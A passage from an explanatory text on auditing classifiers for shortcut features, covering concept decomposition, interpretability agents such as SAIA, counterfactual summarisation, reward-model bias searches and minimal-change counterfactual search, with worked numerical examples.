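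‖A − UVᵀ‖².

Reconstruction error is the total squared difference between the real activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. The table lists the restrictions, with results for ResNet50, a common image classifier. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images.

| Decomposition | Restriction | Rebuilding error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
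| Clustering (k-means) | each row of U contains one 1 and otherwise zeros | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | concept directions are at right angles (VᵀV = I) | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative numbers in U or V | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder | a small network computes U from A, with few non-zero numbers per row | not tested | not tested |

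An invented example with three units shows how the restrictions affect the list.

| Image part | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Water | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Beak and water | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With two clusters, k-means must assign the third image part to either the beak or the water, so it loses the other. PCA rebuilds all three rows exactly, but its directions are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0), up to scale. The first represents beak and water together, and the second represents beak minus water, which is hard to recognise in a picture. NMF also rebuilds the rows exactly, and its only solution separates the beak, (2, 0, 1), from the water, (0, 2, 1). Because NMF's concepts can only add, they tend to correspond to parts of the image.

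Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used NMF in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, treating each position in the image separately. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied it to random crops in *CRAFT*. They chose images by the classifier's prediction rather than the correct label. An auditor should do the same, because a shortcut is easiest to see in images that the classifier misclassifies as "bird".

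A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of concepts while using only a few at a time. For activations a, it computes

u = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Vu,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and V to minimise ‖a − â‖² while keeping most of u at zero, either by penalising large values or by retaining only the largest few. The dictionary can contain more concepts than the layer has units, and one dictionary can serve every class, whereas ACE and CRAFT start again for each.

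### Measuring what each concept does to the output

A concept can help rebuild the activations without affecting the decision. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. The network may represent the grass clearly without using it to recognise the dog. A list based on the decomposition alone would include features that the classifier represents but does not use.

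CRAFT measures importance by multiplying the amounts of all the concepts by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, rebuilding the activations, and running the rest of the network. If Y is the resulting output, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except the i-th)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variation that remains when every multiplier except the i-th is held fixed. It includes the concept's effects in combination with other concepts.

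This can reveal redundant cues that TCAV misses. Suppose the bird detector for which either cue is enough has the score min(1, b + w), where b and w are the amounts of beak and water. For a heron in a pond, both amounts are 1. A slight change in either has no effect, so TCAV's sensitivity is zero for both. The random multipliers often reduce both amounts together, and each concept gets a Sobol index of 0.6.

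In the last layer of most image classifiers, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, which makes the accounting exact. If r is the part of the activations that the concepts fail to rebuild, Zhang and colleagues' decomposition gives

logit = Σⱼ uⱼ(w · vⱼ) + w · r + b,

where w holds the layer's weights and b is a constant. The term w · r is the effect of everything missing from the list. In the three-unit example, let w be (2, 2, 0) and b be −3. Beak and water then contribute 4 each, and an image part with both has a logit of 5. An auditor who had found only the beak would see an unexplained 4 and know to keep looking.

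A small remainder is weaker evidence, because it could still contain a feature that matters in only a few images or only when another feature is absent. Zhang and colleagues extracted between 5 and 50 concepts per class and replaced the real activations with ones rebuilt from those concepts. With 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA, accuracy fell by only 2% to 5%. The concepts were therefore nearly sufficient for the classifier's usual performance, which is also what the concept completeness score measures.

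### How many concepts, and from which layer

The auditor has to choose the number of concepts in advance, which risks merging features or splitting them, as in DISSECT. Reconstruction error isn't enough to determine the right number, because it generally keeps falling as concepts are added.

The same difficulty arises when the search is confined to shortcuts. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares images from different classes that the classifier puts in the same class, such as a waterbird and a land bird that are both classified as "waterbird". It learns K directions in the last layer that are enough to produce the shared prediction. If K is too small, the directions may miss the shortcuts, and if it is too large, they pick up irrelevant information, so Zheng and colleagues tune K by experiment. The method needs misclassified images, so it has nothing to compare if the shortcut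 never misleads the classifier on the auditor's images. It also doesn't name the directions it finds.

The choice of layer matters as much. Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, and late layers to parts and whole objects. ACE used a late layer as a compromise. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured concept quality at successive stages of ResNet50 and found that the last stage generally gave the best concepts. They also proved that several standard importance measures rank concepts optimally at that stage, because the logit is a weighted sum of its activations.

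However, the last layer is also where the network has merged features the most. To separate the classes, the network gradually brings the activations of each class together, which can blend distinct features. The detector that needs only one cue gives the same logit for beak and water together as for either alone, so the logit cannot be a weighted sum of two separate concepts. The network must have combined them before the last layer, and decomposing that layer might produce a single concept illustrated by a mixture of beaks and ponds.

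When a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT recursively breaks it into narrower ones by taking the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and decomposing their activations at an earlier layer. In a test, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people chose which of two groups of crops a given crop fitted better. Experts and non-experts both preferred the narrower concept about three quarters of the time. Participants also had to spot a crop that did not belong. The narrower concepts raised non-experts' accuracy from 61% to 67%, while the experts' increase from 70% to 75% was not statistically significant.

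Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether the finished explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. For a classifier that told huskies from wolves and had a known bias, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people who saw none, compared with 1.34 times for the best heatmap and 1.15 times for ACE. For two species of fox, people who saw CRAFT's explanations were only 0.87 times as accurate as people who saw none. Concept explanations had also done badly in an earlier user study on a synthetic dataset, Two4Two.

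### Building the concepts into the classifier

In the methods so far, the concepts are an approximation made after training. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) inserts a sparse autoencoder into the network, so that later layers receive only the activations rebuilt from the concepts. It uses a B-cos network, whose calculation for any given image reduces to a weighted sum. Each logit is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, even when the concepts come from an early layer. In one photograph of a school bus, for example, the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit.

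The dictionaries contained 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, with 16 to 64 active at each position in the image. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with the original networks. The team checked the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster with FaCT's own ranking than with rankings based on Sobol indices or gradients, especially in early layers.

Sharing concepts across classes helps explain mistakes. When the model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", concepts for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the "basketball" and "volleyball" logits, and one other concept contributed only to "volleyball".

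Thirty-eight volunteers looked at the ten images in which each concept was strongest and rated how interpretable the concept was on a five-point scale. They rated FaCT's concepts well above individual units of the original network. Highlighting the relevant pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point. The volunteers judged whether each set of images showed one recognisable thing, but they did not assess whether the list of concepts was complete or use it to predict a decision.

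The exact sum accounts for everything the modified model uses, but any feature the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is missing from both that model and the list. The original network may still rely on that feature. The weights in the sum also change from image to image, so removing a concept would not lower the logit by the amount of its contribution. Some entries are hard to interpret as features. In one early layer, deleting only a few concepts made accuracy collapse, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set that contributed to every decision.

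Automatic labels are only a rough guide. The team matched concepts to common English words and kept the best of the top three suggestions, but the concept they described as limbs was labelled "flexible", and the one they described as a person in a shirt was labelled "rugby". The auditor has to look at the images, as with the direction labelled "bin" in the railway-car study.

### Grouping explanations instead of activations

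Two studies from 2026 look for recurring patterns in explanations of individual decisions. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start with a known attribute that may be a shortcut, such as gender in a hair-colour classifier. They train one model to predict the attribute and another to do the original task on balanced data. For each image, they compute heatmaps for these two models and the model being audited. Regions where the audited model agrees with the attribute model, after allowing for the balanced model, count as evidence for the shortcut. Regions where it agrees with the balanced model, after allowing for the attribute model, count as evidence for the task. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then sorts the images' combined maps into eight groups.

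The researchers tested this on faces, chest X-rays, birds, tissue slides and skin lesions, using deliberately skewed training sets. For hair colour, the task evidence lay around the hair, and the shortcut evidence lay lower down, near the clothing or background. In one group, the classifier got nine of the ten most typical images wrong. Of those ten images, nine showed men and eight showed blond hair, and blond men were rare in the training set.

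They then turned down the network's activations in a group's shortcut regions and turned up those in its task regions. For one classifier of birds on land and water backgrounds, this cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups from 41.6 to 31.9 percentage points and raised overall accuracy by 3.7 points. Turning down randomly shuffled regions widened the gap by 7.1 points, which suggests that the locations mattered. Covering the shortcut regions in the photographs had little effect on the gap, perhaps because plenty of background remained visible.

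The groups show different places where evidence of one attribute appears, not different shortcuts. Someone has to name and label the attribute first, and an unrelated shortcut could go unnoticed. The method also had more trouble with tissue slides and skin lesions, where differences in staining or colour calibration can affect the whole image. Turning down the shortcut regions did not reliably narrow the gap there, but turning up the task regions as well usually did.

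*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) identifies concepts without access to the classifier's internals or a list of suspected attributes. The method silences parts of a recording or adds noise to them to find which moments drive the decision, then keeps the most important 10%. Six audio-language models describe the sounds in those moments. A text model condenses each audio-language model's descriptions of 30 recordings into five concepts per class, and the method keeps a concept if it appears for at least three of the six models.

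To create known shortcuts, five classifiers were trained on recordings in which a target sound always occurred with another, such as applause with laughter. Four of them did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, so they had learned the shortcut. The largest drop was for liquid sounds that had always occurred with women's speech, where average recall fell from 85% to 58%.

The method identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. For the fourth, wind in bird recordings, it returned only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier recognised dogs without relying on the ticking clocks in their recordings, and the method correctly left clocks out. A method that merely described the recordings might have listed the clocks, so this is an important check, but it is only one case.

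Voting removes errors, but it can also remove real features. One of the six models identified the wind, but the others outvoted it. The text model also had to reject concepts that occurred in other classes, so a shortcut shared by two classes could be lost. Some wrong descriptions still survived, including "explosion" for applause. Bolaños and colleagues suggest that "crowd noise", which appeared for a classifier trained without laughter, could be another shortcut in the data. They found crowd-related labels on 21 of the 30 recordings but did not test whether removing the noise changed the classifier's decisions.

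### Split concepts and shared locations

One feature can appear several times on the list. In one class, ACE listed wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treated them differently. An auditor should test such near-duplicates together, as with the three credit agencies' columns.

Conversely, two features that always appear together merge into one concept. If every image part in the three-unit example contained both beak and water, a single concept in the direction (2, 2, 2) would rebuild the activations perfectly. No decomposition could separate the two features using only those images, so the collection has to include some images with only one of them.

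Even when the network represents colour and shape separately, they can be as hard to tell apart as in a heatmap, because the crops that illustrate "yellow" and "pointed outline" could all show a heron's beak. The audio method has an equivalent problem when applause and laughter overlap, because it selects stretches of time, not individual sounds.

A dictionary shared across classes helps distinguish a beak's colour from its shape. If the concept is also strong in school buses and lemons, it probably represents yellow. This comparison isn't possible when the concepts come only from photographs of birds. To confirm the interpretation, the auditor can recolour the beaks without changing their outline, then change the outline without changing the colour, and see which edit weakens the concept and lowers the logit.

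## Having an AI agent propose and test features

An audit can require hundreds of small experiments, such as changing a beak's colour without changing its outline. An AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code, can do them instead of a person. It suggests a feature in words, generates or edits images with and without that feature, and uses the classifier's scores to revise the suggestion and decide what to test next. The result is a sentence such as "the detector gives higher scores to birds near water", so nobody has to interpret a numbered coordinate. The agent needs only the classifier's scores, not its activations or gradients.

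MAIA, an early agent of this kind, is a vision-language model given the tools that human researchers use (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to name the concepts in a sparse autoencoder. The agent can run up to 25 rounds of experiments before it must choose a label. Naming concepts through experiments is more reliable than matching them to common words, which gave FaCT's concept for limbs the label "flexible".

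MAIA gives its conclusion without first testing it on new images. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added that test in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* and called the new agent SAIA.

### How SAIA revised its account of a teddy-bear detector

SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. It can get the classifier's score for any image, retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest scores, generate images from a description, edit existing images, and summarise what several images have in common. It combines these tools in short programs and updates a list of hypotheses after each experiment.

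In one case, SAIA investigated a teddy bear detector. After several experiments, it concluded that the detector responded more strongly to bears in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model then wrote descriptions for two sets of new images, one of teddy bears in educational settings and one of teddy bears elsewhere. An image generator produced the images, and the detector scored them.

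The highest scores went to images of a child interacting directly with the bear, not consistently to the first set, as the conclusion implied. Classrooms often contain children, which would explain why the conclusion had seemed right. SAIA then used the mismatched images in a new round of experiments to test whether child interaction was the explanation.

SAIA repeats this cycle until the two sets' average scores are far enough apart or it has completed ten rounds. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 in model fees, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

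### A benchmark of 130 detectors

To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 detectors with planted features of 18 kinds, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each detector combines two existing networks, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that detects the planted attribute, such as a beach. If both are present, the detector returns the first network's score. If the attribute is missing, it reduces that score by an amount that depends on a number α between 0 and 1.

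The paper is inconsistent about α. Li and colleagues write that they multiply the score by α, but also that a higher α means stronger reliance. Suppose the first network gives a bird a score of 0.8 and there is no beach. With α at 0.9, multiplying by α only lowers the score to 0.72, which would mean hardly any reliance on the beach, while multiplying by 1 − α lowers it to 0.08. In the appendix, they describe α = 1 as "no discount", which fits multiplying by α, but they also report that accuracy collapses when α rises above 0.5, which fits multiplying by 1 − α. The detectors probably used 1 − α, so the "strong" setting of 0.9 cuts the score to a tenth. At the weaker setting of 0.5, both formulas halve it.

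A language model reads the agent's description and writes prompts for ten images that the detector should score high and ten that it should score low. The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of these 20 images that the detector scores as predicted.

SAIA's average predictiveness rose over successive rounds and ended above that of three alternatives: a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, the best of ten such agents, and a method that only describes the highest-scoring photographs. The best-of-ten comparison shows that the gain did not come merely from making more attempts. However, predictiveness closely resembles the test that SAIA uses to decide when to stop. In a more independent comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the planted feature. When the classifier relied strongly on that feature, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's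 description to the alternatives' 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

The benchmark also favours methods that describe features in words. Li and colleagues specified most of the planted attributes by giving the second network a phrase, so each of those features has a short name. A trained classifier might rely on a texture or camera artefact without a short name.

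### What the agent found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted features. CLIP measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and YOLOv8 finds objects in a scene. They then chose real photographs with and without each attribute that SAIA had reported. The table gives the average scores for each group.

| Model and object | Attribute | Generated images | Real photographs |
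|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist or motorcyclist ("biker") | view from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences are all in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues consider strong support. But the photographs were selected rather than edited, so they may differ in other ways. Pedestrians on crosswalks may also be larger in the frame or less hidden by parked cars, and either could raise the score. For bikers, the gap is five times as wide in the real photographs as in the generated images, so the two sets of photographs may well differ in more than the viewing angle. For a fifth finding, about wine glasses in CLIP, the gap shrank from 0.06 in generated images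 to 0.01 in real ones. Before listing the crosswalk as a feature the classifier relies on, an auditor would want to edit it out of the photographs and check whether the score falls.

### Detectors with two planted features

Each of the 130 detectors relies on one planted feature, so testing the agent on them cannot show whether it would find a second. Li and colleagues therefore built ten more detectors with two features each. Five gave a full score only when both features were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The other five used the same pairs but needed only one of the two for a full score. The table shows how many planted features each agent identified.

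| Rule | Agent | Neither feature | One feature | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Both required | MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either is enough | MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

SAIA found both features for four of the five detectors that required both, but for only one of the five for which either feature was enough. Five detectors of each type are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is what one would expect from the way SAIA decides to stop.

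Suppose SAIA has concluded that the bench detector responds more strongly to wooden benches. It generates ten images of wooden benches and ten of benches made of other materials, and one image in each set happens to show a bench on a beach.

| Rule | Wooden benches with a high score | Other benches with a high score | Images predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden and on a beach | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
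| Wooden or on a beach | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 19 of 20 (95%) |

When the detector requires both features, an explanation that mentions only wood fails badly. Nine of the ten wooden benches score low, so SAIA has to keep looking, and the one that scores high is a clue to the missing feature. When either feature is enough, the same explanation is right 95% of the time. The only sign of the second feature is one high-scoring metal bench on a beach, which looks like noise. If a tenth of benches stand on beaches, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten non-wooden benches does, and the explanation then gets a perfect score. The explanation predicts the detector's behaviour on these images well enough, and the test does not reward SAIA for finding the second feature.

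Li and colleagues themselves suggest that the difficulty arises because the search ends once it has found one attribute. This explanation directly accounts for only one of SAIA's four failures, because in the other three SAIA named neither feature. For the bench detector, it reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, and a beach is a natural setting, so this description overlaps with both planted features without identifying either.

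SAIA's instructions to summarise what the high-scoring images have in common may encourage such answers. Under an either-or rule, those images don't have to share any planted feature. For example, some may show wooden benches in parks and others metal benches on beaches. The summary then tends to describe whatever most of them happen to share. This wrong answer can still pass the final check, because most traditional park benches will score high for being wooden and most modern indoor ones will score low.

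### Searching past the first answer

Li and colleagues propose a tree-structured search as future work, in which the agent would have to look for further features after finding one. Such a search could work as follows:

1. Find one feature and confirm it by editing images.
2. Keep that feature out of every image and look for images that still score high. Whatever raises their scores is an alternative to the first feature.
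3. Keep the feature in every image and look for images that score low. Whatever they lack may be something the classifier requires as well.
4. Repeat both searches from each new finding, keeping the earlier ones fixed.

The lender's rule, "(steady income and clean repayment record) or guarantor", shows why both searches are necessary. If the agent finds the guarantor feature first, it looks for approved applicants without a guarantor and finds that they all have a steady income. It then looks at refused applicants who have a steady income but no guarantor, and finds that they lack a clean repayment record.

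The second step would also catch proxies. If the agent avoided traditional park benches, it would still find high-scoring images of plain wooden planks and metal beach seats, which contradict its description. Ten rounds cost $3, so several extra branches are affordable. Deciding when to stop is harder, because the agent could miss high-scoring images that do exist, for example by never trying to draw a beach.

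### Summarising counterfactuals in words

Candidates can also come from the classifier's own behaviour rather than from an agent's guesses. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, start with counterfactual images and turn them into general statements in five stages:

1. A counterfactual generator changes many images until the classifier's decision flips. This stage uses the classifier's gradient.
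2. A vision-language model describes what changed in each pair, such as "the red thing became purple".
3. A language model reads all the descriptions and proposes rules. It sees the classes only as 0 and 1, so it cannot guess from their names.
4. Other models check whether each proposed feature is correlated with the decision, then add it to images or remove it and measure the causal concept effect.
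5. The user or the system combines the proposed features and tests the combinations in the same way.

The team tested GIFT on 12 classifiers of computer-drawn scenes, each trained to recognise one rule, such as "contains a yellow rubber object". The true rule ranked first after stage 4 for 11 of the classifiers. This fell to 4 classifiers when the vision-language model described each image separately instead of describing the changes between images.

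The twelfth classifier detected red metal objects. The language model had proposed only "red object", with an effect of 43%, and "metal object", with 12%. Combining them in stage 5 produced "red metal object", with an effect of 62%, while "red or metal" had only 17%. GIFT can therefore recover a rule that requires two properties even if stage 3 finds them separately. However, none of the 12 classifiers had an either-or rule, so the experiment did not test GIFT on the kind of rule on which SAIA failed.

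The size of the effect is useful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, but not as a fixed standard. For one classifier that looked for metal objects, the true rule had an effect of 24%. For another that looked for cyan objects, the overly narrow rule "cyan metal object" had an effect of 51%. A 50% threshold would therefore have rejected the true rule and accepted the overly narrow one. GIFT also averages effects before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel.

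Combinations mattered more on real photographs. For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", adding or removing glasses flipped about 10% of decisions, and altering wrinkles around the eyes flipped 9%. The strongest combination, which altered glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles together, flipped 27%. Zablocki and colleagues take the small individual effects as a good sign, because the classifier does not depend too heavily on any one attribute. But small individual effects could equally be a sign of redundancy, as with the heron in the pond.

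GIFT's clearest success was finding a shortcut that few people would guess. The team used a driving classifier deliberately trained to answer "cannot turn right" whenever there were vehicles on the left. GIFT listed "dense traffic in left lane" with an effect of 45%, just behind "dense traffic" in general with 51%. When the team asked a language model to suggest likely biases from the class names alone, it did not mention the left lane. GIFT's summary included the left-lane traffic after about 20 counterfactual pairs.

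The captions limit what GIFT can find. For the computer-drawn scenes, the captioning model could not describe changes in shape or size, so the team left out rules involving them. An auditor can't do this with an unknown classifier, which may rely on shape or size.

### Ranking phrases without editing images

Some newer methods avoid editing images, which is slow. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduced FaithTrace, which tests phrases using the classifier's internal activations. It learns a simple mapping from these activations to CLIP's, which can be compared with text. For each phrase, it finds the direction that would move the classifier's activations towards a better match with the phrase. It then calculates the phrase's influence on the logit in the same way that TCAV calculates sensitivity.

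FaithTrace ranks 130 phrases for each image. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the image.

In one example, a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, and FaithTrace's top phrase was "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the habitat is plausibly a shortcut. Two earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which would fit almost any bird.

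On ResNet-50, FaithTrace's top phrase pointed in a direction that lowered the logit in 3.6% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the better of the two earlier methods. This comparison is partly circular, because FaithTrace selects phrases by the quantity the test measures. In the jay example, a better test would be to replace the wetland with a lawn and check whether the classifier still predicts "heron".

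FaithTrace also cannot return a phrase that is missing from its bank, as Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge, and it explains one image at a time. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead aims to explain the classifier globally, and it needs no dataset. It adjusts text prompts until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate the classifier, then uses a language model to turn the results into a written explanation.

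### Audits of text classifiers and reward models

Similar searches now cover text classifiers, and text is easier to edit than images. Ravuru and Srivastava test only attributes that are associated with a label in the training data. This saves effort, but the search might never test an attribute that BERT learned to rely on during pretraining.

Several recent audits examine reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) looks for features that a reward model prefers and people would not. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and proposes features. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible. The feature's causal concept effect on the reward measures how strongly the reward model prefers it.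 A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, acts as the judge in place of people. The search keeps features that the reward model prefers or the judge disfavours, giving priority to those that meet both criteria, and then generates variations on them.

The audit of Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on a standard benchmark, produced 17 candidate features. On new data, 10 passed both tests. Three others, such as ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", failed only because the judge did not clearly object to them. The reward model demonstrably preferred all 13, so an auditor who wanted every feature the model relies on would keep them all.

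The oddest finding was that the reward model scored answers to political questions higher when they had three spaces between words. The search began with a typing error in one sampled answer, which led the language model to propose "spelling errors" as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the score, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it further, but the one after that, extra spacing, raised it. A search that kept only features with positive effects would have stopped at spelling errors and never tested extra spacing.

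Wang and colleagues also planted three preferences in a reward model to see when the first step would propose them. It proposed a planted feature most often when a moderate share of the sampled answers contained it, and less often when nearly all or nearly none did, though each rate comes from only ten trials. They conclude that they probably missed no obvious and widespread bias, but that their list is unlikely to be complete. The results also depend on the choice of inputs, since the model had a strong preference for lists in answers to how-to questions but none across a broad mixture of prompts.

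The listed features may also be described too narrowly. One confirmed feature, found in answers about invented events, was a brief unsourced quotation attributed to an official. When Wang and colleagues then tested false details in general, the reward model preferred those too. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used a similar process of proposing features and filtering them with counterfactual tests, and derived six suspected biases from 50 pairs of answers. Training on data built to counter such biases improved three reward models' scores on two bias benchmarks, which is indirect evidence that the descriptions were useful.

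### The agent's expectations and its tools

An agent can test only features it thinks of. SAIA's instructions suggest four kinds of bias and give two examples, a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on beaches. The benchmark contains detectors that prefer white objects and others that prefer beaches, so the results may overstate how well SAIA finds unfamiliar features. SAIA did less well when Li and colleagues reversed common associations, for example with a detector that preferred aprons on men. They suspect confirmation bias was the cause. Wang and colleagues did not tell the language model that it was looking for biases, because they feared it would repeat well-known ones.

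A feature that the agent never suggests will not appear in the results. In one of Alavi's training runs, the search for shortcuts produced no suggestions about watermarks or text, so the editor had no such features to test. In another experiment, it produced "contain animals" for a shortcut involving objects beside a car, which was partly right but too vague to count as a strict match.

Image generators also have biases. When asked for "a person wearing a tie", SAIA's generator almost always drew a man. If a tie detector relies on men, these images all score high, and the agent has no low-scoring images to compare them with. Li and colleagues varied the share of men in the generated images from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the planted reliance every time but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blank ones, and SAIA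 detected the problem in 80% of those trials. It often recovered by editing real photographs instead. These results are encouraging for obvious faults, but an edit that slightly brightens every picture would be harder to detect.

An image editor may not be able to change every feature. Painting over part of an image cannot change the weather or the lighting, so Alavi used a second kind of edit for properties of the whole picture. Checking the edits introduces further errors. Alavi had planned to use CLIP to confirm that the main object still belonged to its class after an edit, and to drop a hypothesis if more than 15% of its edits failed this check. But CLIP misclassified 2% to 14% of the unedited pictures, enough to push some correct hypotheses over the limit.

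Rewriting text has a similar problem, since a language model asked to make an answer more cheerful may also correct its spelling. A reward model that gives higher scores for good spelling would then seem to reward cheerfulness. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by rewriting twice. It rewrites a cheerful answer to be neutral, rewrites the neutral version to be cheerful again, and compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the effect of spelling largely cancels out. The method assumes that the two rewrites introduce similar side effects, so it would not help if making an answer cheerful always made it longer.

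## How adversarial methods compare

An AI agent can test only features it thinks of, and an image generator can reveal only features it can draw. Adversarial search avoids both limits by looking for the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, whether or not anyone has a name for that change. Researchers developed such searches to attack classifiers and later used them to explain decisions.

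Other adversarial methods train two players to argue for and against a classifier's decision, using features the classifier has learned. Like the smallest-change search, a debate explains one input at a time, so an auditor needs to know how much of the full list of features either method could find.

### The smallest change that alters the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. For an input x and a desired output y′, they look for a changed input x′ that solves

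min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the classifier's output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, one solves for x′, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. A search can get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood, so Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result. The other solutions can serve as additional counterfactuals.

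One experiment applied this method to a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The table shows how the inputs of one Black student would have to differ for the network to predict an average grade.

| Distance measure | Earlier grades | Exam score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
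| Squared changes, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Absolute changes, scaled | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

Earlier grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so without scaling, a change to an impossible grade average of 5.3 counts as small. Scaling each change by the feature's usual spread corrects this. If the search then adds up absolute changes instead of squared ones, earlier grades drop out of the explanation, even though the network is the same.

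All three counterfactuals change the student's race, which shows that the network relies on it. The counterfactuals for the three white students in the same test never change race, so an auditor who saw only those would have no sign of the bias. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race was irrelevant, and they expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better.

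### How the distance measure chooses the features

A linear score makes the effect of the distance measure easy to calculate. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three features, measured on comparable scales, with weights of 3, 1 and 0.5. The lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0, and an applicant has a score of −2. Approval requires changes that add 2 points:

3δ₁ + δ₂ + 0.5δ₃ = 2.

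| What the search minimises | Change in feature 1 | Change in feature 2 | Change in feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.098 |
| Largest single change | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |

Minimising the total change puts all of it into feature 1, which adds the most points per unit. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so one large change adds more distance than several small ones with the same total. Minimising it therefore spreads the change across the features in proportion to their weights. When only the largest change counts, the other features can move just as far without increasing it, so all three move by the same amount.

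Minimising the total change shows only one of the three features the lender relies on. Minimising the Euclidean distance shows all three and their relative weights. Minimising the largest change also shows all three but makes them look equally important.

Limiting how much each feature can change also alters the result. If no feature can change by more than 0.5, the smallest total change is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which now includes feature 2. An auditor can use such limits to find more features by freezing each one once the search has found it. With feature 1 frozen, the result is (0, 2, 0), and with features 1 and 2 frozen, it is (0, 0, 4).

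The search can also find redundant cues that an auditor would miss by removing one feature at a time. Suppose it can gradually fade the beak, the water, or both in the picture of a heron in a pond. Both versions of the bird detector change their decision only if both cues fade, so the smallest change that works includes both. But in the version where either cue is enough, the logit may not move until both have faded considerably. The gradient is then zero at the start and gives the search no direction, although starting from random points may help.

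### When the change becomes invisible

In photographs, the same search often produces changes that nobody can see. Suppose a linear classifier gives the 196,608 numbers in a 256-by-256 colour photograph weights with an average size of 0.0025. Shifting each number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 256, in whichever direction raises the score adds

196,608 × 0.0025 × 0.004 ≈ 2 points.

That is as much as the loan applicant needed, but the photograph looks the same.

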